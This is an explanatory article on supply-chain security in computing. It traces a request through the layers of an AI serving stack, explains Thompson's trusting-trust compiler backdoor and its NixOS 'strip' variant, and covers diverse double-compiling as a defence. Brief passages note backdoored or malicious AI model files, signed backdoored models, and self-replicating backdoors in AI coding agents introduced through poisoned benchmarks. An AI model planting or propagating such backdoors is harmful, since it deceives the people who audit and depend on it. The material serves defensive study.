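# Supply-chain trust in the computing stack: what can be verified in hardware, software and AI models

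## What a computing system is made of, and what trusting it means

A computing system is a stack of parts from many makers. Chips run firmware, firmware starts an operating system, the operating system runs programs, and the programs use libraries that other people wrote. The system's supply chain is the set of organisations, tools and deliveries through which those parts arrive. Supply-chain security is the study of how a user can know that the parts are what their makers intended and that nobody altered them on the way. The subject is decades older than today's AI models. AI systems run on the same stack and add a trained model, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program.

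A layer is one level of this stack and relies on the levels below it. The easiest way to see the layers is to follow a single request down through them.

### One request, from the application to the chip

Suppose an insurance firm runs an assistant for its staff on a rented server, using a model that its developer lets anyone download. An employee types a question.

The question first reaches the application, which the firm's own programmers wrote. The application holds the question in plain text, usually adds instructions to it, and can rewrite or block the answer. Changes to the application can make the output worse even when the model is unchanged. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced complaints about worse responses to three changes in its coding tool Claude Code and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality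 reports*, the software that runs the model was unaffected.

The application uses libraries, ready-made code that companies and volunteers publish for others. One is BerriAI's LiteLLM, which translates between the request formats of different model providers, according to *Flama* (2026). A library typically runs with all the permissions of the application that loads it, so it can see and change whatever the application can. Early in 2026, attackers got a malicious release of LiteLLM published that stole cloud credentials and login keys, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026).

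The next component is the model file, which consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. It comes from a developer such as Meta, often through the distribution site Hugging Face. Weights are data and do nothing until a program reads them, but some file formats can also carry executable code. In February 2024, researchers reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them.

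Inference software is the program that reads the weights. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) calls the open-source program vLLM the "de facto industry standard" for serving language models. vLLM splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the GPU calculate a probability for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats. It relies on other software for the calculation. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) lists the open-source PyTorch and NVIDIA's proprietary CUDA toolkit. Anyone who controls this layer can read every question, change the weights after they are loaded from disk, or change which word is picked.

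The inference software runs on an operating system, which on servers is usually Linux, developed jointly by thousands of people and companies. The operating system allocates memory and fetches files. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for protecting models on mobile devices, assumes that an attacker may gain the privileges of the kernel, the operating system's core, and could then read or modify any page of memory. On a rented server, the cloud company's own software runs beneath the operating system.

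Firmware is the code stored on the mainboard and inside devices such as the GPU. Chip and board makers write it or buy it from specialist firms. When the computer is turned on, part of the firmware runs before anything else and then loads the operating system. It could alter the operating system while loading it.

Processors are the bottom layer of the system. The CPU runs ordinary programs, and the GPU or a similar chip does the model's arithmetic. Firms such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design these chips, and contract manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make many of them. Every instruction and number passes through their circuits. If a circuit returns a wrong sum or leaves a protected region of memory open, the software running on it can check for the fault only by using that same circuit.

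### Some definitions

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read, and the toolchain turns it into binaries, the files of machine instructions that computers run. People can read binaries only with great effort. The toolchain consists of the compiler, which does the translating, and the assembler, the linker and other tools. It does not appear in the walk above because it ran earlier, on somebody else's machine, but it was used to build every software layer. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean.

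A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length. According to NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different result. Since there are more possible files than possible hashes, some files must share a hash, but finding two such files must be "computationally infeasible", according to NIST's *hash function* entry.

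A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. The signer uses that key to compute the signature, usually from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the signature gives assurance of where the data came from and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the file was harmless when its maker signed it.

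In the technical sense, trusting a component means depending on it, whether or not it deserves that. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct and free of malicious behavior for a given security claim to hold. (NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry is narrower and covers the protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy.) A smaller base is better because there is less to get wrong and less to examine.

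*Here is a GIFT* (2026) gives an example, in lines of code, of the trusted base for the claim that one user's data never leaks to another user of the same model. In the version of the design that relies on special processor features, the trusted base excludes vLLM and its dependencies (3.6 million lines), as well as the host's full Linux system and the cloud software (an estimated 30 million or more). It still includes a minimal Linux kernel (1 million lines), NVIDIA's driver (1.4 million), a purpose-built monitor (5,600), the hardware, and NVIDIA's CUDA runtime, whose length is unknown. A different claim can require a different trusted base on the same machine. A subverted vLLM that cannot leak data might still return a wrong answer, so the trusted base for the claim "this answer really came from this model" must include vLLM and its dependencies.

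### Accidents and sabotage

A lower layer can change a model's answers without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case from August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. On the TPUs, a compiler called XLA translates the model's code into machine instructions. To choose each word, the software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates. A latent bug in the compiler sometimes made that method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting.

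Nobody planted that bug. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants to gain an advantage when a condition of their choosing occurs. From higher layers of the system the two can look alike, and a careful saboteur would want a backdoor to pass for a mistake. Testing is better at finding accidental bugs, because a backdoor can be designed to avoid the tests. Another of Anthropic's three bugs at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. A thousand random test requests would have only about a 0.03% chance of missing a fault that frequent, though testers must also recognise the bad answer, which Anthropic had trouble doing. If a backdoor is triggered by only one particular 64-bit number, a billion random tests have roughly one chance in 18 billion of setting it off.

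### Why a lower layer can falsify a check

The main difficulty of the whole subject fits into a short argument.

1. A check on a computer system is itself a computation. To compare a file's hash with a published one, a program reads the file, does some arithmetic and displays a result.
2. Every computation runs on some layer, and depends on that layer and the ones below for its inputs, its arithmetic and its display.
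3. Whoever controls a layer controls what the layers above get from it.
4. So whoever controls the layer a check runs on, or any layer below that, can make the check come out clean.

An administrator at the insurance firm might run a hashing program on the model file to make sure it is the one the developer released. The program reads the file through the operating system. A subverted operating system can give the hashing program the original bytes and give vLLM different ones. The hash would then match even though the wrong model was answering the staff's questions.

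If the firmware checks the operating system before it runs, something still has to check the firmware. Arbaugh and Farber (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, stated that a layer's integrity is guaranteed if and only if the layers below it have been checked and control passes upward only after those checks are complete. This is a proof by induction, and its first step is the presumption that the hardware is valid. That presumption is needed because, as the patent on the design, *Secure and reliable bootstrap architecture*, states, each level "presumes the correctness (integrity)" of whatever lies beneath it. The component where the checking starts, whose integrity people have to assume, is called the root of trust.

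This argument shows that a subverted layer can falsify a check, but not how often attackers manage to do so. The attacker has to foresee the check, recognise it when it runs, keep the clean bytes somewhere, and stay consistent across every other check that might touch the same file. A check the attacker did not foresee may well detect the subversion.

The argument also does not apply to a check run on separate equipment, because Premise 4 covers only layers at or below the check. If the administrator takes the drive out and hashes the file on a second computer, with chips and an operating system from other suppliers, the tampered operating system is not involved in the check and cannot falsify the result. An attacker would then have to subvert both machines so that their results agree.

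How much this helps depends on what the two machines share. The drive carries its own firmware, which could return false data to any computer. Two servers from different vendors may still run the same Linux release and the same GPU driver. Having the suspect machine read the file and send it across doesn't help either, because it would send the false bytes too. Likewise, an outside auditor helps to the extent that the auditor's suppliers are different and the evidence does not come through the layer in doubt.

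Cloud customers cannot take the drive out. *Bootstrapping Trust in Modern Computers*, by Parno, McCune and Perrig, surveys ways to securely capture a computer's state and communicate it to someone at a distance, such as a user who wants to know whether a web server will protect her data.

### How many parts there are

Cesarano and Monperrus, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, measured how much software an AI system can depend on. They listed the jobs such a system needs done, from collecting data to serving answers, and chose 48 open-source projects, at least one for each job, whose use in production they could document. They then traced the projects' dependencies with package managers, the programs that fetch a piece of software along with everything it requires. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and following the chain of dependencies to its end gives 11,508 packages.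 The projects' own code comes to 82.6 million lines and the inherited code to another 309 million, about 392 million in all. An operator who picks these projects therefore also takes on nearly four times as much code that they didn't pick.

Few organisations would run all 48 projects included in the total, and a single answer depends on much less code. In other respects the count is too low, because it omits the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++, as well as dependencies on the operating system and GPU drivers that arise only when the software runs. It also excludes firmware and chips.

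Small risks add up over so many parts. Let *p* be the probability that any one component is subverted and *n* the number of components. If the components are independent of each other, all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one is subverted is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody has measured *p*, but if it were one in ten thousand, for illustration, the formula would give about 9.5% for 1,000 components and about 68% for 11,508. To hold the total at 1% across 11,508 components, *p* would have to be under one in a million.

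Many real components share maintainers, build services and libraries, so they tend to fail together rather than independently. Suppose, in the extreme case, that one build service produces all 11,508 packages and subverting it is the only way in. The chance of any subversion is then just the 0.01% for the service, but a subversion would affect every package at once. Cesarano and Monperrus find a good deal of this sharing. Common infrastructure, such as the tools for packaging and monitoring software, makes up 51 million of the 82.6 million directly chosen lines, and a compromise there can reach data collection, training and serving together. The value of *p* also varies between parts, since attackers target components that are widely used and poorly guarded. And a subverted package in a monitoring dashboard may have no way to affect the model's answers. The 68% is best read as a reason not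 to rely on each part being *probably* fine, rather than as an estimate for any actual system.

### Three ways to check a layer

One way to check a component is to inspect it directly, by reading the source code or looking at the chip. This requires an inspector who can understand what is there and has time to get through it. At 1,000 lines a day and 250 working days a year, one person would need almost 1,600 years to read 392 million lines. An AI reviewer is far quicker, but it runs on its own layers of hardware and software, which must also be trusted. Inspecting source code also does not show whether the binary was built from that source.

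Another is to recompute the output. If a second party starts from the same inputs, follows the same steps on other equipment and gets a bit-for-bit identical file, tampering on one side alone is very unlikely. Nobody has to read anything, but the process has to be repeatable, and any flaw in the shared inputs will appear in both copies.

The last approach is to rely on a signed statement, such as a company's claim that it built a file from particular source code, or a chip's report of which software it has loaded. This takes by far the least effort and is often the only option for a customer far from the machine. It works as long as the signer is honest and competent and nobody else can use the signing key.

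All three methods work for ordinary software. For trained models, the first two largely fail, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Reading the weights does not reveal what the model will do, and two runs of the same training give different weights, so retraining a model and comparing hashes cannot confirm how it was made. That leaves the signed statement, which requires trusting the signer. They point out that an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster can produce a backdoored model with a valid signed statement.

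## How a build tool can hide a backdoor that its source code does not show

Most programmers would first think to check for a backdoor by reading the source code. By 1974, two people working for the US Air Force had described how an attacker could hide one from even the most careful reader.

### The Multics evaluation

Paul Karger and Roger Schell were testing Multics, a Honeywell time-sharing operating system that the Air Force wanted to use at a Pentagon data centre. They looked for security flaws and also planted their own backdoors, then called trap doors, to see whether anyone would find them. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they report that they put one into the development machine at MIT and then confirmed that Honeywell had shipped it to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless unless one instruction was changed. Their 1974 report contained a hint about the backdoor, but nobody found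 it until roughly a year after publication, when an odd error code came up during a security audit at General Motors, another Multics customer.

These backdoors were patches to binaries, so the source code showed no sign of them. Recompiling everything from source would remove such patches, and the Air Force's contract obliged Honeywell to deliver the source code for that purpose. But Karger and Schell saw that a backdoor could survive recompilation if it came from the compiler. Most of the core of Multics was written in a language called PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An attacker could alter the compiler's binary so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled a sensitive part of the operating system. If it also added the same alteration whenever it compiled the compiler, recompiling everything would put the backdoor back.

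Karger and Schell described this attack but did not carry it out. They judged that it would cost several times as much as the attacks they had carried out, which was still a trivial sum for a foreign intelligence service.

### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson read about the idea in the Air Force report, built it for Unix, and made it the subject of his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). By then he could no longer identify the report, so he cited it as "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell later gave him a copy.

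The lecture starts with a programmers' puzzle, which is to write a program that prints its own source code. The solution is to include a block of data that spells out the rest of the program's code. When the program runs, it prints the block once as data and once as ordinary code, and together these make up the complete source. Using the block twice avoids an endless regress, since a program that quoted its whole text would have to quote the quotation too. Thompson needed two further properties of such programs. Another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra code, which they reproduce along with everything else.

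The second stage concerns something ordinary compilers do. The C compiler is written in C. In C, the two characters \n in a piece of text stand for a new line, and the compiler's source handles them with code that amounts to "for \n, output \n". This code doesn't include the number that the computer uses for a new line. It works because the older compiler binary that compiles it already contains that number.

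Suppose a programmer wants to add \v, for a vertical tab. The circular line won't compile, because the existing binary has no entry for \v. So the programmer looks up the number and writes it, 11, into the source, then compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with the circular line and recompile. The source no longer contains the number, but every later compiler does, because each gets it from the binary that compiled it. Thompson compared this to learning, because "you simply tell it once".

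In the third stage, a backdoor takes the place of the number 11. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. One detected the source of login, the program that checks passwords, and compiled it so that it accepted Thompson's password as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so the other piece detected the compiler's source and inserted both pieces, using the self-reproducing technique to supply their text. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and restored the original source. This is the trusting-trust attack, in which a backdoor in a build tool copies itself into later versions even though their source code is clean.

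The table follows the compiler through two generations. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, ran Thompson's own code and reported these file sizes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), on his blog research!rsc.

| Build | Source code | Compiler used | What comes out | What an audit of the source finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | Compiler source with the added code | Clean | Backdoored compiler, 12,918 bytes | The added code, until the attacker deletes it |
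| Generation 1 | Clean compiler source | The planted one | Backdoored compiler, 12,918 bytes | Nothing |
| Generation 2 | Clean compiler source | Generation 1 | The same file as generation 1, bit for bit | Nothing |
| Login program | Clean login source | Generation 2 | A login program that also accepts the attacker's password | Nothing |

In the last three rows, the malicious code passes from one binary to the next without appearing in the source code that the auditor reads.

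The backdoor does affect the binary, however. A clean compiler turns the same clean source into a file of 10,724 bytes, more than 2,000 bytes shorter than the backdoored compiler's output. A defence called diverse double-compiling uses this kind of difference to detect the attack, but it requires an independent compiler, because descendants of the backdoored one can't provide a clean binary for comparison. Examining the binary's machine instructions could also expose the attack, as long as the program that displays them does so accurately.

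Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His demonstration supports the narrower claim that reading source code is not enough to establish trust when the tools that compile it came from someone else. He also pointed out that he could have targeted an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead of the compiler, and he expected such bugs to be harder to find at lower levels.

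### The original code, and how people noticed it

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked to see it, so Cox asked him for it. The code, dated June 1975, was 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox ran it in an emulator of Sixth Edition Unix, installed the backdoored compiler, and rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source. He could then log in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

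Cox found that the added code uses a text search, not the complicated analysis deep inside the compiler that he had imagined. As the compiler reads each line of a program, the added code compares the line with a few exact lines from the source of login and of the compiler, and appends some text when it finds a match. It does nothing when a programmer asks to see the compiler's intermediate text, because the additions would be visible there. Cox also wrote a modern equivalent for the Go compiler, and it too survived a rebuild from clean source.

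Thompson let the original backdoored compiler out once, in a controlled way. Another Bell Labs group, which maintained a version of Unix called PWB, took a copy. The people involved disagree about what happened next.

Thompson gave his version in a 2021 email exchange with John Linderman, quoted in *Thompson trojan put into practice* (Linderman, 2021). He wrote that a bug of his own made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. The group experimented until they broke the self-copying part, and he was not sure they ever understood what they had. In 2023 he said outright that they had not found the backdoor. Dennis Ritchie, the creator of C, gave a different account in *Joy of reproduction* (Ritchie, 1982). He wrote that the backdoor lasted several months and ended when someone copied in a binary from another system, which would make its removal an accident.

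John Mashey, who used one of the affected machines, replied to Ritchie the same day. In *Joy of Reproduction* (1982), he said that the giveaway was a function name listed in the binary but absent from the source. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018), he added that he thought his officemate had spotted the name, and that he himself had then gone onto Thompson's machine and found the code.

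Mashey's account has the best support. He wrote it down about seven years after the event, he was there, and the code that Cox published does put its additions into separately named functions. The story of the extra byte needs at least a correction. Program files on that system always had an even length, so the compiler would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild, as Cox points out. The surviving code doesn't have this bug, and Thompson says he did not keep the version that did. The two clues are compatible, since Linderman remembered a colleague, Larry Wehr, listing the names in the compiler, possibly because its size had changed.

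In both accounts, the attacker made a mistake that left a clue in the binary. Mashey thought they found the backdoor only because Thompson had been "lazy" and made the extra code a function.

### A backdoor in a tool that only trims files

A standard program called strip deletes function names, like the one Mashey described, and other information that a finished binary does not need to run. It doesn't compile anything or read source code, but Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that it can carry the whole of Thompson's attack.

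They chose the Linux distribution NixOS, a complete operating system that volunteers assemble from published recipes. Each recipe gives the source code of one package and the exact steps for building it. Because building a compiler from source itself requires a compiler, NixOS starts from a bootstrap seed of about twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler and strip. These tools build a new toolchain from source, which then helps to build the next one. After several stages, this produces the standard environment, which builds all the ordinary packages and no longer refers to the seed when it runs. Each build normally ends with a clean-up step that runs strip on the new binaries.

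The attacker in the experiment can replace one program in the seed but cannot change any source code or recipe. This could be someone who has broken into the machine that produces the seed, or who has persuaded the maintainers to accept a new seed. Malka and colleagues replaced strip with a copy that contained extra code. When the bootstrap compiled a new strip from unmodified source, the old strip processed it during clean-up and inserted the extra code. The new strip then did the same to the next one. By the end, the standard environment contained an infected strip, which added the code to the packages it processed.

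The extra code printed nothing during builds, to avoid breaking tests. Otherwise, it printed "You've been pwned!" when a program started, in place of whatever a real attacker might do. The researchers then built the NixOS graphical installer, which has 1,199 package outputs, and every build succeeded. Of the 3,791 programs in the installer that a user can run from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe turns off strip.

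The infected programs included some written in C, Rust and Go. Because strip processes finished binaries, it can affect programs in any language that compiles to them, while a subverted C compiler can directly affect only the programs it compiles. The researchers also ran NixOS's functional tests for this installer, and none failed. These tests start a virtual machine, operate its desktop programs and install NixOS from scratch.

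The count covers programs that users start, on one processor architecture. The prototype cannot infect shared libraries, which hold much of the code that those programs use. Inserting the code broke nothing that the tests cover, but a payload that did more than print a line might still have been noticed. The researchers tampered with their own copy of the seed, and nothing in their results suggests that anyone has tampered with the real seed.

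Malka and colleagues give three conditions that a tool must meet to carry an attack of this kind:

1. The bootstrap relies on a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
2. An older copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
3. The modified copy goes on to do the same job in later builds.

They checked nearly forty programs that the NixOS build steps call by name. Like strip, patchelf meets all three conditions. It changes where a finished program looks for its libraries. The researchers consider install and cp, which copy new programs into their final location, plausible carriers because each package's own installation commands determine which files these two tools handle. Programs such as make, sed and tar meet only the first condition, since they do not normally rewrite finished binaries. The researchers did not check programs that packages call indirectly,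 from their own build scripts.

This list is best read as the tools whose tampering would look like their normal work. Editing binaries is not part of tar's job, but unpacking source code is, and a subverted tar could in principle change the code as it unpacks it. The pattern may not require a conventional build tool. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) applies Thompson's idea to AI coding agents that write new versions of themselves, with the attack introduced through poisoned benchmarks.

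Two people who rebuild NixOS from the same tampered seed get the same infected files, bit for bit, so matching results do not show that the seed is clean. Comparing two compilers also misses the attack if both sides of the comparison use the same `strip`. A much smaller seed, as in the full-source bootstrap of another distribution, GNU Guix, leaves fewer prebuilt programs where a backdoor could hide.

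### Whether the attack is too fragile to last

A common objection to Thompson's attack is that the backdoor should eventually disappear by itself. It has to recognise the compiler's source code, which programmers keep changing. Sooner or later somebody edits a line that the backdoor looks for, so the next compiler is built without the backdoor and nobody ever learns that earlier versions contained it.

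Thompson's own code shows this. It depends on exact lines of text, and Cox found that it does not work on Fifth Edition Unix, released in June 1974. In that edition, the part of the compiler that hosts the backdoor processed only files beginning with the character #, and the compiler's own source file did not begin with #. The backdoor also survived for only months at Bell Labs. As a rough illustration, if each new release of a compiler had a one-in-ten chance of disturbing a line the backdoor depended on, the backdoor would have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of surviving twenty releases.

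An attacker can improve these odds by choosing lines that rarely change. The way users get updates can also help the attacker. Ritchie was adding features to C so quickly in those years that an old compiler often could not compile the newest compiler source. Mashey recalled that users therefore always had to fetch a new binary along with the source, which "helped the trap considerably".

Malka and colleagues say that their version of the attack doesn't read source code. Even if somebody rewrote strip from beginning to end, the old copy would still infect the new one, provided that the new copy was an ordinary Linux program file of the kind the attack can handle.

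This answers the objection in its usual form, but the prototype still relies on recognising a file name. The inserted code passes itself on only if the program it sits in is named "strip", so renaming the tool would stop it. The researchers say that the attack does not require this check, which they included for the experiment along with the visible message. They argue that an attacker could infect only successive copies of strip and wait, possibly for years, until the real target appeared. They did not test this. They ran one bootstrap of one version of NixOS, so the claim that the attack could last that long is based on its design.

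A tampered seed gives an attacker another advantage, which the 12% calculation leaves out. At PWB, a single break in the chain ended the backdoor. In NixOS, every bootstrap starts again from the seed, so if one release broke the chain, the attack could resume with a later release for as long as the tampered seed remained in use. Defenders also cannot tell whether the chain has broken, so its fragility gives them little reassurance.

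### Compiler malware outside the laboratory

Criminals have used programming tools to spread malware, with simpler methods than Thompson's. The Induc virus, which antivirus companies identified in August 2009, infected Delphi, a commercial programming tool for Windows, and did nothing except spread. When an infected program ran on a developer's computer, the virus looked for a copy of Delphi and replaced one of its ready-compiled library files with an infected version. Every program the developer built afterwards contained the virus, although the developer's own source code was clean.

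Like Thompson's backdoor, Induc reproduced and left no trace in the source of the programs it infected. But it did not modify the compiler, and it copied itself when people ran infected programs rather than when they rebuilt their tools. Recompiling the library file from Delphi's original source removed Induc, at least until the next infected program ran, whereas Thompson's backdoor survives recompiling the compiler from clean source.

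XcodeGhost, discovered in September 2015, did not reproduce. Somebody had posted altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing iPhone apps, on Chinese file-sharing sites, and developers used them because downloads from Apple were slow. The altered copies added a component to the apps they built that sent information about the phone to the attacker's server. Infected apps, including the messaging app WeChat, passed Apple's review and reached the App Store. As with Induc, the malware did not appear in the developers' source code. Developers could remove it by downloading Xcode from Apple and rebuilding their apps, because the malware could not get into the versions of Xcode that Apple built.

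Later attackers who interfered with builds, such as those behind SolarWinds and xz, did not need a self-reproducing compiler either. Cox plausibly suggests that this is because hardly anyone checks that the binaries they run match the source, so there are far easier ways to attack a supply chain. The lack of a known criminal case is therefore only weak evidence that the full attack is impractical. It is also weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because the people at PWB caught Thompson's version only through mistakes that a more careful attacker could avoid.

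## Two defences: comparing independent compilers, and building from a tiny seed

Two defences work even against an attacker who makes no such mistakes. In diverse double-compiling, a defender rebuilds the suspect compiler, starting with an unrelated one, and checks whether the result is identical to the original. In a full-source bootstrap, the defender discards nearly all inherited binaries and builds the toolchain from a seed small enough for a person to read in a day.

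### Compiling the compiler twice

The programmer Henry Spencer suggested the first method in a short post in 1998. David A. Wheeler named it and tried it in a 2005 paper, then wrote a doctoral dissertation about it, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009).

Suppose a firm has a compiler binary, A, and the source code, S, that A's maker says it came from. The firm wants to know whether A contains anything that S does not. It gets a second compiler, T, which has nothing to do with the first, and takes three steps:

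1. It compiles S with T. The result is a new compiler, X.
2. It compiles S again, this time with X. The result is another compiler, Y.
3. It compares Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A will almost certainly be different files, because compilers differ in the machine instructions they choose for the same source code, and T may even produce code for another kind of processor. Y and A should be identical, though. If two C compilers translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, the two binaries will differ, but both will print 4. X and A are likewise two binaries of the same program, a compiler, so they should produce the same output, which in this case is a binary.

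Write c(S, K) for the file that a compiler K produces from S, and let P be the compiler that A's maker used. If the maker's account is true, then A = c(S, P), and P itself came from S, since makers commonly use a compiler to build its own final version. X came from S as well. So P and X are two translations of one program. They differ as files but behave alike, and when both get S as their input they must give the same output:

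Y = c(S, X) = c(S, P) = A

If A inherited Thompson's backdoor from P, then c(S, P) is still A, but c(S, X) differs from c(S, P) because P is not a faithful translation of S. T was never exposed to the backdoor, so neither X nor Y has it. With Thompson's own compiler, Y would have been 10,724 bytes and A 12,918.

The only two files that have to match are A and Y, which come from two translations of the same compiler program. People often object that two different compilers never produce identical files, but the method doesn't need them to. Wheeler complains in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that "somehow it does not sink in".

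Some compilers have a parent with different source code, such as an older release. In that case, the firm uses the parent's source in the first step and S in the second, and it has to read both. The 2005 paper did not cover this case, which is why the dissertation's title begins with "Fully".

Wheeler recommends a trial run before the real test, in which the firm repeats the maker's own build and checks whether it produces A. If it doesn't, the firm doesn't know enough about how the maker built A, and could learn very little from a later mismatch. Passing the trial run is no evidence that A is clean, because Thompson's backdoored compiler reproduced itself exactly and would have passed too.

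### What the proof assumes

Wheeler wrote the argument out in formal logic, used a theorem-proving program to find the proofs, and verified them with a separate proof checker. The main theorem is that if Y equals A, then A does exactly what S specifies. When the compiler is its own parent, the theorem assumes, apart from definitions, that T translates S accurately and that S describes a compiler that can itself translate S accurately. The program that compares the files and whatever fetched them must also be trustworthy.

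A second theorem gives conditions under which an honest compiler will pass the test. Y must equal A if the maker's account of A is true, T translates S accurately, and the compiler is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A compiler would break the last condition if it wrote the time of day into its output, or if it chose at random between two equally good instructions and the user could not control the random numbers.

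A mismatch therefore shows that at least one of these conditions is false, but not which one. A backdoor or a forgotten compiler setting could cause it.

The main theorem gives limited reassurance because its assumption about T covers most of what worries the defender. Hardly anyone can prove that a working compiler translates a large program accurately. Wheeler accepts this and writes that passing the test with an unproven T is "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one". The proof is useful mainly because it shows where doubt remains. To escape detection, an attacker has to make one of its few assumptions false.

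A match also doesn't mean that the compiler is harmless. If the source contains a backdoor, A and Y will both contain it and the files will still match. Wheeler's example is Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015, which for a time quietly added telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling could not normally detect such additions. A match does give the firm a reason to read the source code, since it now knows that the source describes the binary.

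A match on one release also does not show that the next release is clean. Suppose an attacker can edit the compiler's source but not its binaries. The attacker adds a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 2 and deletes it from the source of version 3. If the maker builds version 3 with version 2, the new binary has the backdoor although its source is clean. Somebody who tested version 1 and read the source of version 3 would miss it. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack, and the safest defence is to test every release before anyone compiles with it.

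### Four compilers put to the test

Wheeler first tried the method on Tiny C, a small C compiler, using GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, as T. The files did not match, and after much searching he found two causes, neither of them malicious. The older Tiny C had mistranslated one comparison in the newer version's source, so the new binary sometimes generated a six-byte instruction where a three-byte one would do. Tiny C also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two. Once he had worked around both faults, the files were identical.

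This trial shows how sensitive the comparison is, but it could not have ruled out a backdoor in Tiny C that came from GCC. Wheeler used GCC both as T and to build the first Tiny C in the chain, so a backdoor planted by GCC might have appeared on both sides of the comparison.

Wheeler tested detection on two small Lisp compilers by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. The corrupted one could reproduce itself from the correct one's source code, and it compiled an ordinary factorial program correctly. When it compiled a program containing the text "This is the CORRECT login", it changed "CORRECT" to "INCORRECT". Wheeler used an unrelated Lisp system as T, and Y matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one. A listing of the differences showed two added blocks named LOGIN-SOURCE and COMPILER-SOURCE. The second held the compiler's entire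 source code as data, much as in Thompson's self-reproducing program.

A real attacker would choose less revealing names. Disguising the additions would make the mismatch harder to explain, but the test would still find it just as easily, because it only checks whether the files differ.

The largest trial tested GCC's C compiler. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, began with the GCC binary from the Linux distribution Fedora. They gave up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built the binary, and a Red Hat engineer who tried to help could not fill the gaps. Wheeler then built a GCC binary himself and tested that, with Intel's commercial compiler as T. Intel's compiler could not compile several newer versions of GCC, so he used version 3.0.4.

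Here too the first comparison failed. GCC stores the name of the folder it was built in, so both builds had to use the same folder name. GCC's build instructions also should have recompiled a library called libiberty at each stage, but they copied the old one instead, so the resulting binary contained code from two compilers. After Wheeler corrected this, the result matched bit for bit.

The GCC trial shows that the method works on an industrial-size compiler. It provides no evidence about the GCC binaries that people were using at the time, because Wheeler tested one he had made himself. The failed attempt on Fedora's binary probably better reflects what an outsider would have encountered in 2009.

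### Whether the second compiler has to be clean

The firm doesn't have to trust T completely. T can be full of bugs and even contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects how it compiles S. If T does tamper with S, but in a different way from A, the files will still differ. To pass the test, an attacker must have put a backdoor into T that has exactly the same effect on S as the one in A.

The defender also chooses T, and can do so after the attack has happened. An attacker who doesn't know the choice would have to subvert every likely candidate and keep all those backdoors consistent. The defender can repeat the test with several compilers, or write a new one and keep it secret. A homemade T can be slow and incomplete, because it only has to compile one program. Using T for everything would be impractical if it is slow and doesn't optimise, and would again leave people relying on a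 single binary that nothing else checks.

An old compiler can be a good choice, because one finished years before A existed is unlikely to contain code for recognising A. An attacker could alter an archived copy, though, so the tester has to use original disks or compare copies that different people have kept.

Being free to choose T helps more when a language has many compilers, as C does. If a language has one main compiler and one or two experimental alternatives, an attacker can guess what T will be. Shared ancestry is also a danger, because if an early version of A compiled an early version of T, A could have passed a backdoor on to T. Wheeler advises picking a T for which this never happened.

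Independently written programs are a weaker check on each other than they appear, a known problem, because they can share faults. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers worked separately from one specification, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that two programmers may well make mistakes in the same difficult place, but nobody writes a self-copying backdoor by accident, let alone the same one twice. That seems right for accidents, but it does not help against one attacker with access to two compiler makers. In that case, the defence depends on how well the defender chooses T.

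A more serious gap is that the comparison can miss subversion outside the compiler. If both compilations run on the same computer, they share its processor, operating system and other toolchain programs. A subverted linker would add the same code to Y as it had added to A, so the two would match. In the GCC trial, Wheeler did not test the assembler, linker, standard C library or operating system.

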